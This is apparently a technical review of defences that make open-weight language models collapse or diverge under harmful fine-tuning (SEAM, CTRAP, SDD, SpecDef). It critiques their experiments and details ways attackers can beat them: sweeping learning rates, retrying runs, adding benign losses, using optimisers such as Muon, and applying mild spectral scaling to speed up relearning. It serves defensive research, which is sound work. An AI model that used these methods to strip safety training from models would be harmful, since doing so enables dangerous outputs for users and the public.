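Suppose a model has only two weights, with harmful gradient g_h = (1, 0) and benign gradient g_b = (0.6, 0.8). Both gradients have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. An attacker who takes a step of length 0.1 down the harmful gradient changes the weights by (−0.1, 0). This lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and the benign loss by about 0.06, so the attack slightly improves general ability. If SEAM has turned the benign gradient to (−0.8, 0.6), the cosine is −0.8. The same step still lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1, but it raises the benign loss by about 0.08. Similarly, a harmless user who takes a step of length 0.1 down the benign gradient raises the harmful loss by about 0.08.

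SEAM's full objective has two other terms:

L = L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd

The unlearning term, L_ul, raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more in taking them. A logarithm keeps this term from overwhelming the others. The utility term, L_up, is the ordinary loss on refusals that GPT-4o wrote in response to the same harmful prompts. SEAM has no retain loss on harmless text and uses harmless examples only to compute the direction of g_b. Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals preserved general ability better than a retain loss did. When they removed L_up, the model's performance fell almost to chance.

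Minimising a cosine between gradients requires knowing how the gradients change with the weights, which the Hessian describes. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 7 billion rows and columns, far too many to compute. SEAM instead shifts the weights slightly, recalculates each gradient and uses the difference to estimate how the gradient changes. Training took 500 steps, with 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 harmless ones from Alpaca.

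The main attack fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7b on 1,000 other BeaverTails examples for 250 steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs at each learning rate. Harmfulness is the average score, out of 100, that a classifier gave the model's answers. General ability is average accuracy on MMLU and three other tests, one each for truthfulness, science and common sense. Random guessing would score about 25%.

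| Learning rate of attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The undefended model became harmful but kept nearly all its general ability, even at the highest learning rate, so SEAM, and not the learning rate alone, causes the protected model's collapse. The protected model collapsed abruptly as the learning rate rose, keeping about half its margin over guessing at 8 × 10⁻⁵ but almost none at 1 × 10⁻⁴. In the sample answers, the model attacked at 5 × 10⁻⁵ still refused in fluent English, while the one attacked at 1 × 10⁻⁴ produced strings of punctuation and short words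 such as "the" and "to".

Slower attacks also made the model collapse. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 2,500 steps lowered general ability to 40.5%, and 12,500 steps lowered it to 25.7%. LoRA attacks on the attention and feed-forward matrices did less damage, leaving general ability between 43% and 46%, but harmfulness stayed below 9.

The cosine term seems to cause the collapse, since attacks barely affected general ability without it. When Wang's group reduced the term's weight β from 0.01 to 0.0001, the attack at 1 × 10⁻⁴ produced the kind of model an attacker would want, with a harmfulness score of 67.5 and a general ability of 47.3%.

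Harmless fine-tuning worked about as well with SEAM as without it. Accuracy after training was 94.4% with SEAM and 94.0% without it on classifying film reviews, 89.7% and 90.0% on sorting news articles, and 17.3% and 18.8% on school mathematics problems. On MMLU questions about mathematics, medicine and law, the differences were between 0.6 and 1.4 points. SEAM's developers obtained these results on Llama-2-7b. Before any attack, the defence lowered that model's general ability only slightly, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 6.3 points, similar to the MMLU loss that Kuo and colleagues measured independently.

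### CTRAP and SDD: two other ways to cause a collapse

In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that removing harmful knowledge is not enough, because a model with its general ability intact can soon relearn it. In their tests on Llama-2-7b, models protected by RepNoise and another unlearning method lost their advantage over an undefended model after about 400 fine-tuning steps. CTRAP (short for "collapse trap") therefore trains a model to lose its general ability when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data.

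The training objective is

ℓ(θ; alignment data) + λ · ℓ_collapse(θ − α∇ℓ(θ; harmful data); general data)

The alignment loss teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. For the collapse loss, CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training, of size α, and then tests the resulting model on ordinary conversations. The loss is the average of −ln p(e), where p(e) is the probability that this model gives to a fixed token e, such as "error". The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 11.5 if it is 0.00001. Minimising this loss produces a model that works normally with its current weights but would repeat "error" if harmful training changed them.

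A gradient step on harmful data triggers both SEAM and CTRAP. SEAM makes this step increase the loss on harmless text, while CTRAP also specifies what the ruined model should output. TAR simulates harmful training too, but it rewards the model for failing to learn the harmful material, whereas CTRAP rewards it for losing the ability to write.

In the CTRAP experiments, the attacker uploads data to a company, which fine-tunes the model using LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. After an attack with 500 harmful examples, the undefended Gemma2-9B gave harmful responses to 65.5% of test questions, compared with 11.3% for the version defended with CTRAP. For Llama-2-7B, the averages over attacks with 100 to 500 examples were 34.2% and 10.4%. After harmless fine-tuning, the defended models' accuracy, averaged over three models, was within a percentage point of the undefended models' on each of three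 tasks. On Qwen2-7B, however, CTRAP lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 60.5% to 57.5%.

These experiments measure harmfulness better than they measure collapse. A low harmfulness score doesn't establish collapse, because a model that still refuses could also score low. Yi and colleagues support the claim of collapse with loss curves and a sample answer that repeats "error" dozens of times. The company also fixes the learning rate in this setting. An attacker with the weights could choose any learning rate, and SEAM's results changed completely between 8 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴.

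*SDD* (Self-Degraded Defense; Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler method. It fine-tunes a model on about 8,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a good answer to an unrelated question. For example, a request for help with bullying a child online might be paired with a short biography of J.K. Rowling. The researchers select the answers at random from harmless datasets and use a text-similarity model to replace any that are relevant.

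The SDD paper attributes the collapse to the attacker's training, which makes the attacker's answer y_c to a harmful prompt x more likely than the model's original answer y_o. In an ordinary safe model, y_o is a refusal, so the attack reduces refusals. In an SDD model, y_o is a well-written answer about something else, so the attack should reduce the model's tendency to write good answers in general.

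The last step of this argument is weak, because a biography of Rowling can become less likely as an answer to a question about bullying without becoming less likely as an answer to a question about Rowling. The accompanying theorem shows only that general accuracy falls for some parameter values in a simplified model. The case for SDD therefore depends on experiments like the one below. That experiment used AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, for the attack and ordinary chatbot conversations for harmless fine-tuning.

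| | Llama-2-7b: MMLU | Llama-2-7b: OpenBookQA | Llama-2-7b-chat: MMLU | Llama-2-7b-chat: OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 38.9 | 31.4 | 46.4 | 33.4 |
| SDD | 45.8 | 31.8 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| SDD after harmless fine-tuning | 45.9 | 32.6 | 49.1 | 35.0 |
| SDD after harmful fine-tuning | 25.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 13.8 |

SDD had little effect on the chat model's scores before an attack, and harmful fine-tuning then lowered its MMLU score almost to chance. Chen and colleagues do not report what the same attack did to an undefended model, so the training settings might explain part of the fall. The evidence of collapse is stronger for SEAM, which was compared with an undefended model under the same attack.

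SDD also reduced harmfulness. After attacks with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, 50%, 80% and 80% of the undefended chat model's answers received the highest harm rating, compared with 0% in each case for the chat model protected by SDD. The protected model's average rating was between 1.6 and 2.6 on a five-point scale, so some of its answers may still have been harmful to a lesser degree. SDD was less effective on the base model, which had no earlier safety training, with 15% to 21% of answers receiving the highest rating.

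### Does a collapse deter the attacker?

Chen's group explicitly changes the aim from refusing harmful requests to not producing harmful answers, a standard that a ruined model meets. According to Wang's group, weak training by the attacker then leaves the refusals in place, while strong training destroys the general ability that made the model worth attacking. Rosati's group uses the same reasoning when it counts a doubling of perplexity as a successful defence.

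The argument requires that no affordable attack produces a model that is both harmful and capable. Wang and colleagues consider a model compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10 and its general ability is above 30%. None of the attacks in their main comparison, which used Llama-2-7b, passed both thresholds. By the same rule, though, at least three of their other results count as successful attacks:

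- Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness score of 12.6 and a general ability of 35.5% after an attack at 5 × 10⁻⁵.
- Llama-3.2-3B had a score of 17.5 and a general ability of 40.4% after an attack at 1 × 10⁻⁴.
- Llama-2-7b had a score of 11.7 and a general ability of 49.7% after an attack at 2 × 10⁻⁵ with categories of harm that SEAM had not seen in training.

The undefended models scored 78.0, 77.4 and 27.1 under the same attacks, so SEAM still prevented most of the harm. But the dilemma is a matter of degree, and whether it holds depends on where the thresholds are set.

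The argument that ruining the model deters attackers assumes that they need its general abilities. This is plausible for someone who wants help with a long technical project, but less so for narrow tasks. An attacker who wanted only to identify people's gender from their biographies, as in Henderson's experiment, would not care whether the model could still do mathematics. MLAC would hinder this attacker because it blocks the task itself, but a loss of other abilities would not. The argument also assumes that the attacker needs to fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues found that SEAM-protected models could produce harmful answers without the fine-tuning that triggers the collapse.

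**The attacker cannot easily keep or restore that ability.** Wang's group tried to repair a collapsed Llama-2-7b by training it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes. Its general ability score rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%, whether the examples were harmless, harmful or an equal mixture. Counting repeats, the repair used 500,000 examples, compared with 1,000 in the original attack. This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can't reverse the damage.

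The attacker might find it easier to prevent the damage. In the two-weight example with a cosine of −0.8, the average of the two gradients is (0.1, 0.3), and a step of size η along it lowers both losses by about 0.1η. The harmful loss falls ten times more slowly than with the harmful gradient alone, but general ability improves as well. Lowering both losses would be impossible only at a cosine of −1.

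Wang's group tested a version of this attack by adding a loss on harmless text to the attacker's objective. As the weight of this loss increased from 0 to 0.20, SEAM's harmfulness score rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and its general ability from 42.7% to 44.6%. The defence held at every weight tested, but both scores were rising at the highest weight, which favours the attacker. The group lists attacks that preserve general ability as a subject for further work.

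An attacker who has downloaded open weights still has the original copy, so they can delete a collapsed model and try again with different settings. If each run costs c and a fraction q of the settings they might choose would work, finding one at random costs c/q on average. At $10 a run, with one working setting in 50, the attack would cost about $500. A collapse doesn't raise the cost of a run, and may lower it, because the attacker can stop as soon as the output becomes nonsense. The defence therefore protects the model only if q is very small, and a handful of collapsed runs isn't enough to show that it is.

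The premise fits CTRAP's setting better. The company keeps the weights, so a customer who wants another attempt must submit another job, which the company can inspect.

The attacker may also have access to an unprotected model of similar quality. Henderson and colleagues point out that restricting access to one model achieves little if an equally capable one is openly available, and the same applies to making a model self-destruct. SEAM and SDD protect versions of Llama and other models whose unprotected weights are already public. For the defence to help, a developer would have to release only the protected version, and even then an attacker could use a competitor's model.

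### Harmless users with some harmful data

A defence that deters attacks by destroying the model could also destroy it for people who never meant to attack it. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on customer messages that include threats or abuse. Those messages could trigger the defence, which responds to gradients whatever the company's intentions.

The two-weight example suggests that a small amount of harmful data should be safe with SEAM. If 20% of the examples are harmful and 80% harmless, the harmless ones dominate the combined gradient, which is (−0.44, 0.48). A step of size η down this gradient lowers the benign loss by 0.64η and raises the harmful loss by 0.44η.

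Wang's experiments with mixed data are consistent with this. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on Alpaca with some of the examples replaced by harmful ones, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The SEAM model's general ability was 52.6% with 5% harmful data and 50.8% with 20%, close to the 50.9% before training. Its harmfulness scores were 5.5 and 9.5, compared with 27.5 and 76.6 for the undefended model. At this learning rate, a user with contaminated data would have kept a working model that was safer than one without SEAM. The researchers describe a gradual loss of utility as contamination increases, but these figures show hardly any.

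The same group also trained a SEAM model on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound sensitive, and this did not set off the collapse. The model's score for general ability rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and the share of safe requests it wrongly refused in a separate test fell from 16% to 8%.

CTRAP's results are less informative for these users. Yi's group mixed 5% to 25% harmful data into film reviews. At 25%, Gemma2-9B gave harmful responses to 3.3% of test questions with CTRAP and 28.4% without it. The researchers report that mixed data also activate the trap, but more gradually. Their main accuracy results for harmless tasks come from clean data, so it is unclear how well a customer's model would work if a quarter of the training examples were harmful. For SDD, Chen and colleagues tested purely harmless and purely harmful fine-tuning, but not a mixture of the two.

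Even for SEAM, the evidence covers only one model and one learning rate. With purely harmful data, the collapse came at twice that rate. A harmless user who trained at 1 × 10⁻⁴ on data with a few harmful examples might still avoid the collapse, since the gradient from the harmless examples would dominate, but Wang's mixed-data experiment did not test this case.

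## What happens as the scaling grows: the experiments

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, is meant to make any later training of a model diverge while leaving its outputs as they were. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues present it in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the stretching factors along its principal directions. SpecDef multiplies some of these values by a number α and inserts a compensating matrix after each scaled one, which cancels the effect on the model's outputs. Small changes to the compensating matrix then act on much larger activations, so they alter the outputs far more. The loss therefore has a higher curvature, meaning that it bends more sharply as the weights change, and with a large enough α ordinary training steps overshoot.

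Rosati and colleagues tested how large α has to be for the defence to work on language models and image generators. Sufficiently large values of α made every run in their language-model sweeps diverge, but small values often made the attack faster than with no defence.

In the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the defender scales the 25 largest singular values in each of five weight matrices, chosen at random from the value and output matrices of the attention layers and the gate matrices of the feed-forward layers. The attacker then fine-tunes all the weights with AdamW, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and clips unusually large gradients, a common precaution against instability. The researchers run every attack with three random seeds. The seed changes both the order of the data and which matrices the defender scales.

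The attacker tries five learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, the range in which the undefended model trains usefully. Below this range, that model never reached the target within the 510 steps of the relearning attack. Above it, its loss fluctuated and its perplexity doubled. SpecDef lowers the highest stable learning rate as α grows. Once that rate drops below 10⁻⁶, the attacker should have no rate that is both stable and fast enough to be useful. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, describes the result as a lock on training for any downstream task.

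### How to read the results

A run stops when the model passes 60% on the harmful task, when its perplexity on general text doubles, or when the attacker's steps run out. Each result is the average number of steps over the three seeds, followed in brackets by the average score at the last step. A dagger (†) means that at least one seed diverged, and a double dagger (‡) means that all three did.

The table gives some of the results for SpecDef. For relearning, the score is accuracy on the held-out WMDP-Bio questions, and the model at α = 1 is the ELM-unlearned model without scaling. For harmful fine-tuning, the score is the share of answers classified as harmful.

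| Attack and learning rate | α = 1 (no scaling) | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning, 10⁻⁶ | 120 (0.616) | 176 (0.424)† | 13 (0.204)‡ | 10 (0.216)‡ |
| Relearning, 10⁻⁵ | 26 (0.658) | 16 (0.243)‡ | 10 (0.217)‡ | 10 (0.201)‡ |
| Relearning, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 (0.651) | 10 (0.218)‡ | 10 (0.190)‡ | 10 (0.184)‡ |
| Harmful fine-tuning, 10⁻⁶ | 293 (0.619) | 33 (0.674)† | 13 (0.617)† | 10 (0.043)‡ |
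| Harmful fine-tuning, 10⁻⁵ | 63 (0.651) | 13 (0.622)† | 10 (0.268)† | 10 (0.029)‡ |
| Harmful fine-tuning, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 (0.747) | 10 (0.249)† | 10 (0.159)‡ | 10 (0.028)‡ |

In the relearning attack at 10⁻⁶, the model without scaling takes 120 steps to reach a score of 0.616. With α at 10,000, all three seeds diverge after about 13 steps, at an average score of 0.204. The unlearned model had the same score before the attack, so training broke the model before it recovered any of the knowledge. The researchers check the model every ten steps, so an average of 13 means two runs stopped at step 10 and one at step 20. An entry of 10 means all three runs had stopped by the first check.

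Cells with a single dagger are harder to interpret, because they average runs that diverged with runs that did not. A run that doesn't diverge can stop early only by reaching the attacker's target. In harmful fine-tuning at 10⁻⁵ with α at 10,000, all three runs stopped at step 10, with an average score of 0.268 and a standard deviation of 0.441. Three scores with this average and spread must be close to 0.01, 0.01 and 0.78. Two runs had apparently broken the model, while the third had made it harmful without doubling its perplexity. This cell therefore seems to include a successful attack, although Rosati's group interprets every marked cell as a defence by collapse.

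The standard deviation also explains an odd entry for relearning. At 10⁻⁶ with α at 1,000, the average of 176 steps has a standard deviation of 288, which fits two runs that stopped at step 10 and one that lasted all 510 steps. The 510-step run is a rare case in which scaling seems to have slowed the attack. In almost all other cases, the scaled model either diverged or learned the harmful task quickly.

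### Earlier defences at the same learning rates

The researchers ran the same relearning attack against ten earlier defences. They used models that other groups had trained and published, which avoids the risk of testing a poor copy of someone else's method. The table shows the average number of steps the attack took to reach 60%. Where the attack used all 510 steps without reaching 60%, the final score is in brackets.

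| Defence | Score before attack | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.482 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 0.204 | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 0.259 | 510 (0.558) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 0.325 | 510 (0.468) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 0.227 | 510 (0.444) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 0.290 | 510 (0.307) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 0.408 | not tested | not tested | 510 (0.476) | 126 |

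GradDiff is an unlearning method that combines gradient ascent on the hazardous data with ordinary training on harmless data. Its average of 223 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ is consistent with two runs that reached the target after about 80 steps and one that never did. The four defences missing from the table are circuit breaking and three versions of NPO, which unlearns by making unwanted answers less likely. At 10⁻⁵, the attack needed 23 to 43 steps against these four.

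At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, seven of the nine defences applied to Llama models withstood all 510 steps, and TAR kept the score almost unchanged. At 10⁻⁵, all nine failed within 70 steps on average. An attacker does not need to know the right rate in advance, because trying five takes only a few hundred short training steps. Developers' claims of strong resistance therefore mean little unless they have tested a wide range of learning rates.

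Hossain and colleagues searched for the best training settings for each pair of attack and model. They also found that most defences of this kind failed, so the failures are less likely to be due to something specific to Rosati's set-up.

The relearning test probably makes recovery look somewhat easier than it is. It trains on questions in the same format as the test, whereas TAR and the filtered models were attacked with hazardous documents in their developers' own tests. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the original Llama model rose from 48% to 61% in ten steps, after seeing only 60 questions. So few questions can hardly have taught it that much biology, so part of the gain probably came from learning how to answer questions in this format. This may help explain why TAR failed after 66 steps here but resisted one of its developers' attacks for 1,000.

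It may also explain the result for filtering, which lasted longest at 3 × 10⁻⁵ but failed after 126 steps. At 10⁻⁵, the filtered model initially withstood the attack, but its score passed 60% in about 200 steps when the researchers averaged the gradient over more examples before each update. The filtered model is not a version of Llama, so its step counts are only roughly comparable with the others.

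For harmful fine-tuning, the researchers could compare only TAR and RepNoise. At 10⁻⁶, both models resisted for 2,597 steps. At 10⁻⁵, the TAR model became harmful after 76 steps and the RepNoise model after 130, compared with 63 for the undefended Llama-3.1-8B. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the RepNoise model became harmful after only 63 steps, or fewer than 400 examples. Its developers reported a score of 0.12 after an attack at that rate with 10,000 examples from the same dataset. The tests may differ in batch size and other settings, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the original result as a general measure of resistance.

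### Small multipliers speed up attacks

Against some attacks, SpecDef with a low α is worse than no defence. In harmful fine-tuning at 10⁻⁶, the undefended model took 293 steps to reach the target. The average fell to 33 steps with α at 1,000 and to 20 with α at 2,500. At least one seed diverged in each case, but the average scores were 0.674 and 0.650. Any seed that stopped this early without diverging must have reached the target.

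Scaling can help the attacker because it makes the model's outputs more sensitive to changes in the weights. If the training step is small enough not to overshoot, the same change in the weights then gets the attacker further. Training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ is rather slow for the undefended model, so moderate scaling can bring it closer to the best speed.

RepNoise is the clearest example, because no seed diverged. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, only about 10% of the RepNoise model's answers were harmful after 2,597 steps. With SpecDef added at α = 1,000, the same attack reached 70% after 40 steps, and at α = 2,500 it reached 64% after 23 steps. A developer who combined the two defences at these settings would have lost the protection that RepNoise gave at this learning rate.

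The researchers suspect that RepNoise slows training by making the loss flatter in the directions that matter for the harmful task. A flat loss has small gradients. During attacks that RepNoise resisted, the gradients became very small and the loss stopped changing. The singular values of the RepNoise model were close to those of an ordinary Llama model, so the flatness would have to come from how the weights line up with the activations. Enlarging the singular values makes the loss steeper again, which would undo this effect.

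The researchers also turned the same idea into a new attack on earlier defences. An attacker who holds the weights can apply SpecDef with α at only 10, which sharpens the loss without making most training runs diverge. The researchers scaled 20 layers this way in each of seven defended models, all of which had withstood 510 steps without scaling. Six of them then reached the target, after 23 to 196 steps on average. TAR did somewhat better, with an average final score of 0.510 and at least one seed that diverged. The attack also cut the number of steps needed for an undefended Llama model from 100 to 20, so part of the effect is unrelated to the defences.

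Scaling also accelerated harmful fine-tuning in the larger GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. The attacker applied LoRA at rank 8 to the feed-forward matrices in three layers. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the attack took 580 steps without scaling and 16 steps with α set to 1,000 in five layers. The average score in the scaled setting was 0.67. At least one seed diverged, but Rosati's group describes this setting as a failure to prevent the attack.

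In the image experiments, weak scaling sometimes left the model worse after an attack than no defence at all. The researchers used a version of Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, from which other researchers had removed the ability to draw nudity. The attacker tried to restore this ability by training a LoRA for 50 passes over 50 images. A detector then checked a fixed set of generated pictures for nudity, sometimes finding several instances in one picture.

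The detector found 59 instances before the attack and an average of 311 afterwards. Scaling a single matrix by 1,000 raised the average after the attack to 408, with a standard deviation of 41 across seeds. Scaling five matrices by 100 raised it to 420, but the standard deviation of 146 makes that increase much less certain. The paper presents such settings as outside the method's intended use. A developer still needs to know how much scaling is enough, because a model with too little behaves normally before release, with no sign that it is easier to attack.

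### Mixed outcomes depend on which matrices the defender scales

At somewhat larger multipliers, one seed may diverge while another produces a working harmful model, and an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success. In the main harmful fine-tuning experiment, seeds gave these mixed results at every value of α from 1,000 to 10,000, except at the highest learning rate, where all seeds diverged at 7,500 and above.

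An attacker can't rerun the experiment with another seed, however, because the seed also determines which matrices the defender scaled, and that choice is fixed once the model is released. Mixed results across seeds could mean that every protected model is vulnerable to some orders of the data, or that only some random choices of matrices protect the model. The experiment doesn't vary the data order and the choice of matrices separately, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

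Other tests suggest that the choice of matrices explains much of the variation. Scaling one matrix at a time by 10,000 worked far better for some types of matrix than for others. With an attention output matrix, harmfulness after the attack was 0.06 or lower in each of three layers tested. With a value matrix, it was about 0.01 or lower. Scaling an up-projection matrix in a feed-forward layer worked fairly well near the start of the model, where harmfulness was 0.09, but in the middle and near the end harmfulness was about 0.55.

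The main experiments chose matrices at random from the output, value and gate matrices. Gate matrices were generally ineffective in early layers, so some draws could have protected the model much less than others. A defender who chose only output and value matrices would probably need a smaller α than the main results suggest.

The number of scaled matrices also matters. The researchers repeated harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one, two, five and ten matrices, again chosen at random. This table shows the results at 10⁻⁶, where divergence is hardest to achieve.

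| Scaled matrices | α = 1,000 | α = 5,000 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 (0.53)† | 83 (0.55)† | 83 (0.57)† |
| 2 | 26 (0.62)† | 10 (0.58)† | 10 (0.55)† |
| 5 | 20 (0.69)† | 10 (0.59)‡ | 10 (0.64)‡ |
| 10 | 16 (0.72)† | 10 (0.65)‡ | 10 (0.40)‡ |

With only one matrix scaled, at least one seed still did not diverge after α was raised tenfold. With five matrices scaled, all seeds diverged once α reached 5,000. The defender can therefore scale a few more matrices instead of using a much larger multiplier, although each scaled matrix makes the model larger.

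With five matrices and α at 5,000 or 10,000, every seed diverged at every learning rate in this test, whereas in the main experiment, with the same values, at least one seed did not diverge for most learning rates. This test used new random draws and may have used a different version of Llama. Three seeds are too few to locate the threshold for divergence precisely, and a defender who relied on either experiment alone could misjudge it by a large factor.

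Scaling more of the singular values in a matrix has a similar but weaker effect. The researchers tested relearning with α at 10,000 and deliberately weak settings. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, no seed diverged when they scaled only the largest singular value, some diverged when they scaled between 2 and 25, and all diverged when they scaled every one. At 10⁻⁶, no seed diverged however many singular values they scaled, and the attacks took between 325 and 400 steps on average. Scaling more singular values therefore cannot always make up for too little scaling elsewhere.

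### Large multipliers make every run diverge

Consistent divergence began at a smaller α for relearning than for harmful fine-tuning. Against relearning, an α of 2,500 was enough to make every seed diverge at all five learning rates. Against harmful fine-tuning, 10,000 was too little in the main experiment and 1,000,000 was enough, but the researchers tested no values in between on that model. With α at 1,000,000, all runs had diverged by the first check, and the classifier labelled fewer than 5% of their answers harmful on average.

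The threshold depends somewhat on the starting model. On a model already unlearned with GradDiff, every relearning run diverged at α = 1,000. A Llama model with no unlearning gave similar results to the ELM version, so SpecDef does not seem to need prior unlearning to make training diverge. However, SpecDef leaves the released model's answers unchanged, so it still needs an unlearning method to hide the knowledge.

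Combining SpecDef with TAR worked better than combining it with RepNoise. Under harmful fine-tuning, every run on the TAR model diverged at α = 5,000 and above. On the RepNoise model, runs with some seeds did not diverge at 10,000, and runs diverged consistently at all learning rates only at 100,000. Combining defences can therefore lower the multiplier that SpecDef needs, but a developer would have to test each combination. Adding TAR would also bring back the loss of general ability that SpecDef avoids.

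On GPT-OSS-20B, the change was abrupt. With α at 1,000, the attack at the lowest learning rate succeeded quickly in at least one seed. With α at 10,000, all seeds diverged within ten steps at all three learning rates tested, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. Rosati's group compares this to a phase transition, in which a small change in conditions produces a sudden change in behaviour. But the tested values of α were a factor of ten apart, so the change could be more gradual than it looks.

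The image experiments required scaling more matrices. Against the nudity attack, scaling five matrices by 10,000 left an average of 271 instances of nudity. Scaling 25 matrices by 10,000 reduced the count to zero, as did applying a factor of 1,000 to all 48 matrices that connect the text to the image. IMMA, an earlier defence for image generators that trains against simulated attacks, left 128. A model that can no longer draw anything would also have a count of zero, so the count doesn't establish whether the model still draws good pictures.

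The last image experiment shows most clearly how the usable window of learning rates closes. The researchers took a version of Stable Diffusion that could no longer imitate Van Gogh and trained it on 20 pictures in his style, again for 50 passes. They measured how much each defence reduced the similarity between the model's pictures and a set of Van Gogh references. If the similarity after the attack is 0.8 without a defence and 0.4 with one, the reduction is 50%. In the table, similarity is based on visual features, and SpecDef is applied to all 48 matrices.

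| Learning rate | IMMA | SpecDef, α = 10,000 | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | −5.7% | 68.6% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.5% | 44.1% | 44.2% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 60.6% | 32.9% | 40.4% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 52.5% | −7.5% | 33.9% | 50.4% | 77.2% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 54.6% | −9.0% | −2.0% | 38.6% | 77.2% |

The value 77.2% recurs because all the pictures in those runs had turned black. With α at 10,000, SpecDef prevented the attack at the three highest learning rates but not at 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷. Each tenfold increase in α extended its protection to a learning rate about ten times lower. With α at one billion, all the pictures were black at every learning rate tested.

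IMMA, by contrast, works well at low learning rates and barely at all at high ones. Some of its apparent success at the lowest rates may be only because training was too slow to restore the style. The earlier defences for language models also did best at low rates, so a comparison with SpecDef favours them if it tests only low rates and favours SpecDef if it tests only high ones. The language-model sweeps for SpecDef stop at 10⁻⁶, but this one goes down to 10⁻⁷, where α had to be larger.

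### Optimisers that take account of curvature

AdamW does not measure curvature directly, so an attacker who knows that the defender has made the loss curve sharply could choose an optimiser designed for such conditions. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the diagonal of the Hessian, which is the loss's curvature along each weight, and take smaller steps where the curvature is higher. Muon discards the singular values of the update to a whole weight matrix, so that a few large directions cannot dominate it. Rosati and colleagues repeated the relearning attack with all three optimisers.

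Sophia did not help against SpecDef. With α at 1,000, every seed diverged at all three learning rates tested, after 10 to 13 steps. AdaHessian did slightly better, as at least one run did not diverge at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but every run diverged once α reached 10,000. Both optimisers use only the diagonal of the Hessian, and the group's analysis of a small network suggests that they failed because scaling placed the sharpest curvature mainly outside it.

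Muon was the most successful optimiser for the attack. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, it needed 316 steps to reach the target without scaling and only 140 with α at 1,000, and no seed diverged. At 10⁻⁵, it failed to reach the target within 765 steps without scaling, but reached it in an average of 335 with α at 1,000. SpecDef at this multiplier therefore made the Muon attack faster. With α at 10,000, at least one run at the lowest learning rate did not diverge, and all runs diverged only when α reached 100,000.

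A defender therefore needs a multiplier up to 40 times larger against an attacker using Muon than the 2,500 that was enough against AdamW. The paper's conclusion that these optimisers do not defeat SpecDef is fair for large values of α, but not for moderate ones. The researchers also tried only three learning rates for each optimiser on the language model, a narrower search than for AdamW.

They searched much more widely on a toy problem, where they trained a tiny network to separate 200 points on two intertwined spirals. For six optimisers, including Adam, they tried learning rates down to 10⁻⁹ and retuned the rate after scaling. The best rate for Adam fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. No other optimiser did better after scaling. Careful tuning did not restore the accuracy of this very small network, but that is weak evidence about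 a model with billions of weights that already contains most of the knowledge the attacker wants.

Curvature-aware optimisers worked better against some of the earlier defences. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, Sophia broke GradDiff after 73 steps and TAR after 86, while AdamW took 223 and 126. AdaHessian was less reliable, and every TAR model it attacked diverged. Tests of new defences should include these optimisers, since a defence that resists one optimiser can fail quickly under another.

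### The released model before any attack

Scaling hardly changed the model's behaviour before any further training. The table gives the change in each score after SpecDef. Winogrande tests pronoun resolution, ARC tests school science, and HellaSwag tests the completion of everyday descriptions.

| α | MMLU | Winogrande | ARC | HellaSwag | WMDP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
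| 100,000 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| 1 billion | +0.1 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.02 |

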